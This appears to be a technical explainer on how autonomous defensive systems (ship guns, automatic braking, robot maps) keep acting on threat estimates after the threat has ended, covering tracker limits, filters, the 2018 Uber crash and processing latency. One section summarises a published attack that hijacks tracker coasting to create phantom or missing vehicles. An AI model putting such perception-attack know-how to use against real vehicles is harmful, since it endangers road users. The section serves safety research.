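# Acting on threats that have ended: stale threat estimates in autonomous systems

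## What a threat estimate is and how it becomes stale

An autonomous defensive system is a machine or program that detects a danger and acts against it without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles, cars that brake by themselves for pedestrians, and security software that locks out intruders. Each system takes in readings, estimates from them what is dangerous and where, stores that estimate, and responds to it rather than directly to the danger. The *threat state* is the system's current stored estimate of whether something is dangerous, what it is, where it is and what it is doing.

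A threat estimate is usually accurate enough, but it becomes wrong when the world changes and the estimate does not. For example, the missile has dropped into the sea, or the pedestrian has stepped back onto the kerb, but the threat state still shows a danger. A *stale state* is an estimate that was supported by evidence when the system made it, is no longer true, and still guides action. An estimate that was wrong from the start is a different fault with different cures. An old estimate that is still true is not stale, and neither is an outdated one that no action depends on.

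### The loop and its memory

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles, is one of the simplest autonomous weapon systems. The US Navy lists its functions as search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that Phalanx can perform all of these without operator input.

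The cycle has four steps. The radar sweeps the sky and picks up an echo (sensing). Software compares the echo with earlier ones, works out a course and speed, and checks whether the object fits the profile of an attacking missile (estimating). If it fits, the software selects it as a target (deciding) and the gun fires (acting). The radar then sweeps again, because the shots may have changed the situation, and the cycle repeats. During this second pass, kill assessment tests whether the missile is still a danger. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older fact sheet, ends its list of functions with "cease fire", so engineers have to design how the gun stops as well as how it fires. The gun stops firing when the threat state changes, which may be some time after the missile has gone.

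Memory enters at the estimating step. One echo gives a position; a course takes several, so the software has to keep the earlier ones. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the general form of this for a robot that cannot see its whole surroundings. They split the robot's control program in two. A "state estimator" combines the previous estimate, the last action and the newest observation into a new estimate, and a policy picks the next action from that estimate alone. The estimate is a set of probabilities, b(s), one for each state s that the world might be in. After action a and observation o the new value for a state s′ is

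b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all the old states s. T is the probability that the action turns the old state into the new one, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the divisor only makes the results add up to 1. In words: take the old estimate, move it forward by what the designers assumed about how the world changes, then weight each possibility by how well it explains the new reading.

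Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with equal probability on those three. When it tries to step east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After one step east, if it doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for the four squares are 10, 45, 0 and 45 percent. After another step east with the same observation, they are about 10, 16, 0 and 74 percent. The second observation could change the estimate this much only because the program had kept the previous estimate.

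The same formula shows how an estimate can persist after the threat has ended. When no observation arrives, the system can only update the old estimate using T. If T includes the chance that missiles crash and intruders leave, the estimated threat declines over time, but if T gives threats no way to end, the estimate stays the same for as long as the system runs. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world changes, which designers of real defences do not have.

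They also argue against storing only the most probable state, because an agent that doesn't account for its own uncertainty cannot tell when it should stop and look again. A threat state recorded only as "hostile", with no probability or time, looks the same after an hour as it did after a second.

### Force after the reason has gone

*Escalation* ordinarily means an increase in force. For a machine that acts on stored estimates, the word must also cover continuing to use force after the reason for it has gone, because the tenth burst fired at a harmless wreck needs justification as much as the first burst fired at a missile. Safety engineers already count this as a distinct fault. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare list four types of unsafe command: a necessary command that is never given, a command that is itself unsafe, a command given too early or too late, and an action that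 "stops too soon or applied too long".

The *release delay* is the time between the real end of a threat and the moment the system stops acting against it. In a hypothetical example, a missile breaks up and its debris returns echoes for half a second. The software then waits through one more second of empty sky before it drops the target, and the gun takes a tenth of a second to stop. The release delay is 1.6 seconds, including one second of deliberate waiting.

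A threat can end while the object that posed it is still present. A common measure of danger on the road is time to collision. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that reproduces the UN regulation on automatic emergency braking, defines it as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. If the driver in front speeds up until the gap stops shrinking, the cars are no longer on course to collide, even though the sensors still detect the car ahead. A system that releases its brakes only when the object disappears would keep braking for no reason.

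### Three errors that look alike

Suppose a car with automatic braking stops hard for a steel plate lying flat in the road, which was never a threat. On another day, a child runs out and the car brakes, but it keeps braking after the child has run back to the pavement, with a lorry close behind. That threat was real but has ended. On a third day, the car misses a real threat and does not brake at all when a man crosses the road at night.

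The steel plate and the child can look like the same mistake from outside, since the car brakes for nothing in both cases. Better recognition would have helped with the plate but done little for the child, because the car recognised her correctly and then kept braking too long after she was gone. Making the car more sensitive, so that it detects the man in the dark, will probably also make it brake for more steel plates. Under the UN regulation, false warnings and false braking should not become so common that drivers switch the system off.

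The distinction also determines which accidents are relevant evidence. Many of the best-known accidents with automated weapons involved aircraft that were never a threat. They show how badly a first identification can go wrong, but we can learn little from them about what happens when a correct identification becomes outdated.

An intermediate case arises when a harmless object is misjudged because an input to the estimate, such as a setting or a map, is out of date. The self-driving test cars of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group followed routes that staff had mapped beforehand, including kerbs, road markings and buildings, and compared sensor readings with that map. If roadworks moved a lane and the map still showed the old one, the software would plan along the old lane, and a car parked legally beside the new lane would appear as an obstacle directly ahead. The parked car was never a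 threat, so the error belongs in the same category as the steel plate, but its cause is staleness, and someone would have to update the map to fix it because a better camera would not help.

### How long to remember

A defensive system needs to remember earlier readings, even though they can become stale, because sensors miss things and objects pass behind other objects. Kaelbling and colleagues call it naive to act only on the latest reading, because their robot would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Doing this to avoid stale states would have worse results in a defensive system. If a radar detected a real missile on 80 percent of its looks, each independent of the last, and the software dropped the target at the first miss, the system would track the missile through ten looks only about 11 percent of the time, and the gun would have to keep starting again during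 the attack.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software predicted each object's path from its class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and its *track*, the record of its detected positions. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. It assumed that an object newly classed as "other" was stationary, and did not treat it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. The software could therefore treat a person walking steadily across the road as a stationary object in the next lane. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

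A system has to keep acting for a while on threats it is not currently detecting, and the designer can choose how long. If that time is too short, the system may disengage the gun or the brake while the danger is still real, and if it is too long, the system will act against a threat that has ended. Reducing one error increases the other, so no setting eliminates both. Better evidence that the threat has ended makes this trade-off less severe, and the system can sometimes gather that evidence by looking again. The framework of Kaelbling and colleagues treats a second look as an action like any other, one that takes time and is valuable for what it reveals.

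### Leveson's account: the model and the process

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson set out the general theory of this kind of mismatch in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She treated safety as a problem of control, whereas most accident investigators at the time looked for a chain of events that began with something breaking. A controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to find out the state of that process, and a model of it. The model may have one variable, as in a thermostat, or a great many, as in air traffic control. In every case it contains the current state, the required relations between the variables, and the ways the state can change, and the controller uses feedback to keep it up to date.

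In her account, accidents most often happen when this process model no longer matches the process. Her examples, all of which she says have happened, include software that raises the landing gear of an aircraft on the ground and software that fires a missile at a friendly object. These examples show that such mismatches occur and can kill, but showing that accidents most often happen this way would take a count.

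Leveson's (2026) restatement for the process industries, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes controllers as acting on "beliefs". Thomas (2024) uses the same word in teaching slides, with the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in mid-air because its model indicates that the craft has already landed. In software, the word is shorthand for the values of variables, which stay the same until an instruction overwrites them.

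A model can be wrong from the beginning. It can also become wrong later, because feedback is missing, false, late or badly processed, or because one part of a system changes while the others don't. Leveson adopts the term "asynchronous evolution" for that last case. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but the software in its inertial reference system had not been changed to match. Stale threat estimates are the subset of wrong models that were once correct and became wrong when the world changed. The missile fired at the friendly object is not an example of one, unless the object had earlier been an enemy.

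Her account has two consequences for defensive systems. First, the system can fail even when no part is broken. The radar, the computer and the gun can each meet its specification while the gun fires at wreckage, so testing the parts separately will not find the fault. Second, a controller whose feedback arrives late needs a model that predicts when its own action will have taken effect. Without one, the system can fire again at a target it has already destroyed, because its threat state still lists the target as a threat until the radar echo shows otherwise.

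### From milliseconds to years

*Latency* is the time between an event and the action that takes account of it. Sensors sample at intervals and computers need time to process each sample, so even the latest estimate describes the recent past. At 45 miles per hour, the top speed at which Uber tested in Tempe, a car travels two metres in a tenth of a second.

Tracks go stale within seconds. When detections stop, tracking software usually continues to predict the object's position for a time, which engineers call coasting. During that time, the system may be following something that has turned away or no longer exists.

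Over minutes, the stale item is more often a mode, an alert or a reported position. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s was fired on a bearing and an estimated range at an enemy ship that kept moving after launch. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains that if the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed. A ship that makes 30 knots could be anywhere within about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and within four times that area after an hour. The wider search allowed for the ageing of the ship's position, but not for the ageing of the other half of the estimate, that a ship found there is still the enemy. Modes can last even longer, because many end only when something resets them. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk,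 which exploded in 2014, a protection system closed the gas discharge after two high-level alarms. Leveson notes that the control system provided no automatic reset, and the discharge stayed closed.

The oldest inputs to a threat estimate are databases, design assumptions and training data, which can be years old. Work writes that autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets. Faster sensors do not update that library, so a gun's control loop can refresh its tracks many times a second and still check them against a list that nobody has revised since the ship left port. A similarly old assumption helped cause the Moerdijk explosion, though it was a stale estimate of safety rather than of threat. Tests had once shown that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the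 years, but nobody repeated the tests, and designers and operators continued to treat a runaway reaction as impossible.

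## How trackers keep an object alive after detections stop

Software that follows moving objects usually works in two stages. A detector lists the objects in each camera frame or radar scan on its own, and a tracker links these detections over time into tracks. Detectors miss objects often enough that a tracker must be able to continue a track through a gap. This also keeps a track going after the object has left, because the first missed detection looks the same in both cases. How long the track continues depends mostly on a few numbers the designer sets in advance.

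### The life of a track

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) introduced SORT, a simple video tracker that many later ones extend. SORT represents each object by a rectangle around it in the image. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives its cycle in pseudocode. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where the rectangle of each existing track should be. It then pairs predicted rectangles with detected ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and rejects any pair that overlaps too little. The tracker updates each matched track with its new detection and resets that track's count of missed frames to zero. For each unmatched track, it raises the count by one and deletes the track if the count has reached a limit. Each unmatched detection starts a new track.

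New tracks go through a trial period because detectors sometimes report objects that are not there. The tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) treats each new track as tentative for its first three frames. A tracker needs repeated detections to accept an object and repeated misses to drop it, and designers can set the two numbers separately. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) cite a recommended setting of six frames to create a track and 60 to delete one, for video at 30 frames per second. At that setting, the tracker takes a fifth of a second to create a track and two seconds to delete it after detections stop. Jia and colleagues add that real systems usually use smaller values for both.

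SORT itself used a far shorter limit, deleting a track after one missed frame, according to the *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023). Its designers considered their predictions too poor to rely on for long, and early deletion saved computing time. An object that reappeared received a new track. That is acceptable in software that counts people in a video, but not for a gun that has to follow a missile. The two published limits differ by a factor of 60, although the objects are much the same, because the designers wanted their trackers to do different things.

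### Coasting

Most trackers make their predictions with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For each track it stores a best estimate x, usually position and velocity, and a matrix P that describes how uncertain that estimate is. To predict the next frame, it calculates

x⁻ = F x and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F contains the assumed motion, which in SORT is constant velocity. Q adds some uncertainty at each step, because real objects don't move exactly as F assumes. When a detection z arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

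x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

H converts the estimate into an expected sensor reading, so the bracket is the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. K sets how much of that difference the filter uses to correct the estimate. K is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise. The correction also makes P smaller.

While a track is coasting there is no measurement z, so the filter only repeats the prediction step, and the uncertainty grows. Suppose a track starts coasting with standard deviations of 1 metre in position and 2 metres per second in speed, and the two errors are unrelated. Leaving out Q, the uncertainty in position after t seconds is √(1 + 4t²) metres, or about 2.2 metres after one second, 4.1 after two and 10 after five. If the object turns, the real error can be much larger, because the filter keeps extending the old course in a straight line.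 *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) criticises SORT for using its predictions directly in place of corrected estimates while a target is hidden, so that each prediction builds on the errors of the one before.

P describes only where the object might be. The equations assume that the object exists and cannot lower the probability that it does. If a missile falls into the sea, its track can keep coasting along the predicted path, with the uncertainty in its position correctly calculated, even though the missile is no longer there.

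Growing uncertainty can prolong the track. Some trackers accept a match anywhere within a region that grows with P, so a coasting track can match detections from further and further away. If another object passes through that region, the tracker may assign its detection to the old track and reset the count of misses to zero.

Random false detections have the same effect. If a tracker deletes a track after 60 consecutive misses, each false detection close enough to match the track restarts the count. If such detections occur in 2 percent of frames after the object has gone, the average wait for 60 misses in a row is 118 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is almost four seconds instead of two.

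### Existence probability

A fixed limit on misses doesn't account for how good the sensor is. A single empty scan is strong evidence that an aircraft has gone if the radar almost never misses one, but weak evidence if the radar is poor. Trackers can take this into account by storing an *existence probability*, the probability that an object is still there given the detections and misses so far. The best-known method for a single object is the Bernoulli filter, which updates this probability together with the estimate of the object's position.

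Let r be the existence probability before a scan and p the chance that the sensor detects an object that is present. A scan can come back empty because the object is absent, which has probability 1 − r, or because the sensor overlooked it, which has probability r(1 − p). *An Implementation of the Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Trajectory Filter via Dual Decomposition* (2018) gives the sum of the two as the likelihood of a missed detection. Dividing the second by the sum gives the new existence probability, and after n misses in a row it is

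r(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ (r(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − r)

The table starts from an existence probability of 99 percent. Its last column adds a 5 percent chance that the object leaves before each scan, which the formula omits.

| Misses in a row | Sensor detects 90% | Sensor detects 50% | Sensor detects 50%, object may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 91% | 98% | 89% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 96% | 73% |
| 3 | 9% | 93% | 53% |
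| 4 | 1% | 86% | 34% |
| 7 | under 1% | 44% | 5% |

The probability that the object is there falls below one half after two misses with the better sensor and after seven with the poorer one. The track starts at odds of 99 to 1 that the object is there, and each miss multiplies those odds by 1 − p, which divides them by ten for the better sensor and by two for the poorer one. If the track had started at 99.99 percent, it would have taken four misses with the better sensor and 14 with the poorer one. A tracker that assigns an object an extremely high probability therefore needs much more evidence to drop it.

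The designer also chooses the value of p, and may choose it wrongly. Suppose the sensor detects 90 percent of present objects, but a cautious engineer has set p to 0.5. The tracker then holds the track of a departed object for seven scans when two would have been enough. A low value protects against losing a real threat, but it prolongs every response to a threat that has ended. If the engineer instead sets p to 0.9 for a sensor that detects present objects only half the time, the tracker will drop a real object after any two misses in a row, and the chance of missing it on both of any two given scans is one in four.

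The right value of p changes with distance, weather and the sensor's settings. *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements* (2026) models p as a function of the target's state and the threshold a signal must exceed to count as a detection. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the sensor miss more real objects. If p isn't lowered to match, the tracker will treat each miss as stronger evidence that the object is gone than it is. The paper reports that including the threshold in the model improves tracking, and it mentions other filters that estimate an unknown p as they run.

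The simple formula also leaves out the chance that the object departs between scans. The full Bernoulli filter includes it, in a prediction step that *Split Happens!* (2022) writes as

r⁻ = p_b (1 − r) + p_S r

where p_S is the chance that a present object is still there at the next scan and p_b is the chance that an absent one appears. In the last column of the table p_S is 0.95 and p_b is zero, and the probability falls below one half after four misses instead of seven. Departure matters most when the sensor cannot see the place at all. If a wall blocks the view, p is zero and an empty scan is no evidence of anything. The simple formula then gives 99 percent for ever, while the version with departures falls below one half after 14 scans.

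Another weakness is that the formula counts every miss as independent evidence, although real misses come in runs. A lorry that hides a cyclist in one frame will hide her in the next. With p at 0.9, four hidden frames, or little more than a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second, would bring her existence probability below 1 percent. This is the best argument for long limits such as 60 frames, but a long limit also keeps objects that have vanished in plain view. A more precise solution is to calculate what the sensor could have seen. *Split Happens!* does this by making p depend on the sensor's field of view, so that misses count against an object only where the sensor had a chance to detect it.

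### Occupancy grids

Some systems keep track of places instead of objects. An *occupancy grid* divides space into cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something. A robot can plan a path through the empty cells without identifying what fills the others. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes a three-dimensional version, released as free software, that many robotics projects have used.

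OctoMap takes readings mainly from laser scanners. When a beam ends in a cell, the program counts a hit, because something there must have reflected the light. When a beam passes through a cell, it counts a miss. The program stores the probability P that a cell is occupied as a log-odds value, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), so that it can combine evidence by addition. A value of zero means a probability of 50 percent. In their experiments, Hornung and colleagues added 0.85 for a hit and subtracted 0.4 for a miss.

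Without a limit, these sums adjust too slowly when something moves. If a parked car produces 100 hits in a cell, the cell's value rises to 85, and after the car drives off, it takes 213 misses to bring the value below zero. After 1,000 hits, it would take more than 2,000 misses. The longer the car had been parked, the longer the map would keep showing it after it left, even though a long stay is no reason to doubt that the car has gone.

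OctoMap therefore limits the stored value to between −2 and 3.5, or about 12 and 97 percent, an idea that Hornung and colleagues took from earlier work on grid maps. Nine misses are now enough to clear the cell, however long the car was parked. A cell at the lower limit needs only three hits to count as occupied, so the map adds obstacles faster than it removes them, which suits a robot that must avoid collisions. The limit also discards information, because a wall that the scanner has hit ten thousand times gets the same value as a box that it has hit five times, and nine bad readings in a row would remove either of them. Hornung and colleagues chose their values by experiment for mostly static surroundings that change occasionally, so the same values may not suit crowds or traffic.

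The limit does not help with a cell that no beam reaches, which keeps its value until the scanner looks there again, however long that takes. OctoMap can also show the map at lower resolution by merging eight cells into one larger cell. For navigation, it gives the larger cell the highest value among the eight. Hornung and colleagues describe this as the conservative choice, since a robot should not drive into a block of space that contains an obstacle. However, one outdated cell can then make the whole block count as occupied.

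### Persistence filters

OctoMap gives a hit or a miss the same weight whether the object is a wall or a sleeping cat. In 2016, Rosen, Mason and Leonard, in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, proposed a model in which the expected lifetime of an object matters too. Their *persistence filter* assigns each feature of a map an unknown survival time T. The feature is present until T and absent afterwards. The sensor overlooks a present feature with probability P_M and reports an absent one with probability P_F. After a series of observations Y, the probability that the feature is still there at time t is

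p(Y | T ≥ t) × p(T ≥ t) ÷ p(Y)

The first factor is the evidence from the sensor. The second is the chance that a feature of this kind lasts until time t, which falls as t increases, even without new observations.

Suppose a robot sees a mug and a refrigerator in a kitchen and then stays away for a week. Mugs stay in one place for ten days on average and refrigerators for a thousand, and each object's chance of being moved is the same every day. When the robot returns, the filter estimates a 50 percent chance that the mug is still there and a 99 percent chance that the refrigerator is. The robot looks and detects neither. If its sensor misses an object that is present one time in five and almost never reports one that is absent, the probability for the mug drops to 17 percent, but the refrigerator's is still 97 percent. The robot should conclude that the mug has gone and look again for the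 refrigerator.

*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) identifies three limits of the method. It allows only one pattern of survival for each feature, somebody has to supply that pattern in advance, and it treats a feature that has vanished as gone for good. A filter that has settled on "absent" is therefore hard to change back, even when new detections arrive. In a defensive system, this would leave a stale all-clear after a threat had returned. Perpetua adds "emergence filters", which model how long an absent feature takes to return, and switches between the two kinds of filter as evidence comes in. It also keeps several possible patterns for each feature and learns them from data, so it can represent changes such as an office door that is open on weekdays and closed at weekends. The paper reports more accurate estimates than similar methods gave, on both simulated and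 real data.

*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) presents HiPer, a filter that estimates how long each object will stay in place. HiPer starts with how long objects of similar appearance and size stayed in place in its training data. It then adjusts the estimate to the individual object, so a mug that never moves gets a longer expected stay than one that moves every other day. In 116 of 120 simulated sequences of household scenes, HiPer was better than the older persistence filter at predicting which objects would stay. But when the filters had to decide what to delete, HiPer had higher rates of both premature deletions (10.2 percent, against 8.9) and stale entries (1.3 percent, against 0.8).

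Canh and colleagues also varied the deletion threshold. When HiPer deleted objects whose predicted presence fell below 50 percent, it kept 1.9 percent of departed objects and deleted 8.5 percent of present ones too early. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent reduced early deletions to 4.5 percent but raised the share of departed objects kept to 13.7 percent. One competing method never deleted anything in the simulated scenes because of two settings that look harmless separately. Its confidence in unseen objects declined only to a fixed minimum, and the single miss it received at each visit was too little to push that confidence past the deletion threshold.

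The results from real rooms were less encouraging. In scans of 47 real indoor environments, only 23 objects left. Later scans included 46 cases in which one of these objects was absent, but the scan covered the old position and found it empty in only seven. Every method that Canh and colleagues tested, including HiPer, kept more than three quarters of the departed objects. In a separate simulation, they gave their filter the true departure rate of every object, but its predictions did not improve by their main measure. They concluded that further gains would more likely come from better evidence than from better assumptions about lifetimes. For a defensive system, this is a reason to put effort into a second look before a better model of how long threats last.

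Learned lifetimes also seem unlikely to carry over to threats. On a small set of real rooms where people had rearranged objects at random between almost every visit, the older filter, which uses one rate for all objects, predicted better than HiPer in four rooms out of five. People who move mugs and chairs do so without regard to the robot, but an attacker who knows how long a system expects an intruder to stay can deliberately leave sooner or return later.

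### Attacks on track persistence

Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit coasting in camera-based tracking for self-driving cars. Brief interference with the detector can give an existing track a false velocity. When the interference stops, the detector works normally again, but the tracker keeps extending the false course until the track reaches its deletion limit. The real object has lost its track and has to go through the trial period for a new one. With the recommended settings, a parked car could seem for up to two seconds to be pulling into the lane, which could cause an emergency stop, or a car ahead could be missing from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second, which could cause a collision.

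Persistence does protect against cruder attacks. An attacker who only hides an object from the detector must do so for 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops it, which requires a success rate above 98 percent per frame. In the experiments, attacks on three consecutive frames succeeded almost every time when aimed at the tracker, but at most 25 percent of the time when aimed only at the detector. Jia and colleagues used only 20 video clips, selected by hand from a random sample of 100, and altered the recordings on a computer. They counted an attack as successful when the real object no longer matched any existing track, and did not test whether a car would brake or crash.

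The false course outlasts its cause by the same mechanism as a stale state, although strictly it is not one, because it was never true. Some of the same remedies apply. A shorter deletion limit would remove the phantom sooner but would not prevent the attack, which needed only two or three frames on average under all the limits that Jia and colleagues tried. A tracker could also check a sudden change of course against a second sensor, such as a radar that measures speed directly. Researchers had been judging attacks and defences by the detector's accuracy, and Jia and colleagues recommend measuring the tracker's output instead, because the car acts on that output.

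### Discarding history too early: the Uber crash

In the 2018 Tempe crash, the software made the opposite error by discarding evidence that was still good. Whenever it reclassified an object, it dropped the object's earlier positions. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how often this happened.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Less than half a second later, it used laser scanner data to reclassify her as "other". Over the next four seconds the class switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. After nearly every change the software had no history to work from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted a few tenths of a second, the software built up a short history and predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left of the car, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally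 would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, although she was walking steadily towards it. By then she was already partly in the car's lane, and the software, again treating her as stationary, planned to steer around her.

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when steering around the pedestrian was no longer possible. By then the car had travelled almost 90 metres since the first detection, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

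If the software had kept her positions, they would have formed a line across the road. That alone might not have saved her. Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the assumption that a bicycle follows its lane could still have affected the predicted path. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also found that the classification and prediction problems were known types of limitation whose risks Uber had not managed adequately.

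Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's own estimate covers many changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Keeping history through a change of class is also risky. If the "vehicle" in one frame and the "bicycle" in the next are two different objects, the tracker gives the second the course and speed of the first, and the car may brake for something that is not moving towards it.

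## How processing delay makes a system act on the past

A coasting tracker acts on the past because detections have stopped, but processing delay can make a system act on the past even when detections arrive on every frame. If a pedestrian steps back onto the kerb while the software is still processing an image of her in the road, the car brakes as if she were still there. Latency therefore sets a minimum for the release delay. Even a system that drops a threat as soon as its software registers that the threat has ended will keep acting on it until the new reading has passed through the system from sensor to brake.

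### A latency budget

Engineers add up latency stage by stage, from the sensor to the brakes or the steering. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| Stage | What takes the time | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera collects light and reads out the image | 10 ms | 0.2 m |
| Transmission | The image travels to the computer | 30 ms | 0.6 m |
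| Inference | A neural network finds the objects in it | 80 ms | 1.6 m |
| Tracking | Software links them to earlier detections | 10 ms | 0.2 m |
| Planning | Software chooses a path and a speed | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
| Actuation | The brakes or the steering respond | 120 ms | 2.4 m |
| Total | | 300 ms | 6.0 m |

In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) describe a driving computer that Sony Honda Mobility developed for production cars. The computer took an average of 296 ms from the camera's exposure to a finished plan, not counting the time the car needs to carry out the plan. They measured this in stationary and predefined scenarios, and expect more variation in real traffic.

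Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) estimate the missing stage in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. Using a remotely driven car in Luxembourg, they measured a delay of about 500 ms from the remote driver's hand movement to the picture on the driver's screen. The mobile network accounted for only about 25 ms of that, the camera for about 120 ms and the steering for about 270 ms. They could not measure the camera and steering delays directly, so they estimated them by subtracting the stages they could measure. Adding the 270 ms steering delay to the figure for the Sony Honda computer gives 566 ms, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels about 11 metres. This is only a rough guide, because it combines two different vehicles and brakes may respond faster than steering.

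Passing messages between programs can cause much of the delay. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-scale vehicle running Autoware.Universe, a free driving package. It took 522 ms on average to turn sensor data into a driving decision, not counting sensor capture or actuation. Message passing, which includes converting and copying the data, took 369 ms of that. He and Shi also report a 99th percentile of 1,037 ms, meaning that one decision in a hundred took longer than that, but the true value is probably lower. Their figure is exactly the sum of the 99th percentiles of the four stages, which would be right only if all four tended to be slow at the same time.

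Timing only the neural network understates the processing delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) installed publicly available driving models on a laboratory vehicle and allowed each 1.2 seconds to produce a plan. DriveVA needed 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds from reading the camera to finishing the plan. Five of the six models they timed on board met the deadline on inference time alone, but only three met it on total time.

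### Age of information

Once a reading has got through the system, the system goes on using it until the next one replaces it, so the information it acts on is usually older than the latency alone. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-time status*, asked how often a source should send updates to someone who needs its current status. The measure they used now has the name *age of information*. If u(t) is the time at which the source generated the newest update to have arrived by time t, the age is

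Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Suppose a sensor takes a reading every T seconds and each reading takes d seconds to arrive. A reading is d seconds old when it arrives and d + T seconds old when the next one replaces it, so the latest available reading is d + T/2 seconds old on average. With a reading every 100 ms and a delay of 150 ms, the age ranges from 150 to 250 ms and averages 200 ms.

The vehicle test by Huang and colleagues fits this formula. DriveVA's delay was 1.50 seconds. If a new plan also came about every 1.5 seconds, the image behind the plan in use should be 2.25 seconds old on average. The measured median was 2.26 seconds.

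An old reading may still be true, but the older it is, the longer a change can go unnoticed. If a threat ends just after the sensor takes a reading, the estimate cannot reflect this until d + T later, which is 250 ms in the example. Any time the tracker waits before deleting the object adds to this delay.

### Why a high frame rate does not guarantee fresh data

A higher frame rate shortens T but does not change d. The Sony Honda computer produces a plan every 100 ms, and each plan describes the world as it was about 296 ms earlier, so the computer is processing roughly three images at any time. The information in its latest plan is between 296 and 396 ms old. If it produced plans twice as often with the same delay, the average age would fall from 346 to 321 ms.

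Sampling faster can make the data older if readings arrive faster than the software can process them and wait in a queue. On the vehicle that He and Shi tested, the laser scanner delivered up to ten scans per second, but the program that worked out the car's position needed 122 ms per scan. Their set-up kept only one waiting message, so it dropped some scans. If it had queued every scan, after one minute the program would have been working on a scan almost 11 seconds old, while still producing about eight results per second.

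Queues cause delay even when the software is fast enough on average, because readings sometimes arrive in bursts. In the simplest mathematical model, readings arrive at random, take a random time to process, and wait their turn. If the average processing time is S and readings keep the processor busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average age is

S × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ))

With an average processing time of 10 ms, ten readings per second give an average age of 110 ms because readings are rare, and ninety per second give 102 ms because readings wait so long in the queue. The best rate is about 53 per second, with an average age of 35 ms. Kaul and colleagues point out that the best rate neither makes the fullest use of the channel nor gets each update through fastest. Updates get through fastest when the source sends very few, because they rarely have to queue. Yates and Kaul, in *Real-Time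 Status Updating*, found that a best rate also exists when a source shares the queue with other traffic.

He and Shi's remedy is a shared area of memory in which each new reading overwrites an old one, so that no queue can form. After they installed it for the positioning program, the program's output rose from 7.5 to 9.5 results per second. They calculate that using it throughout the vehicle, which they did not do, would cut the average delay from 522 to 290 ms. Overwriting also discards readings, which is usually the right choice for a system that has to know what is happening now, as long as the tracker does not count a skipped frame as a missed detection.

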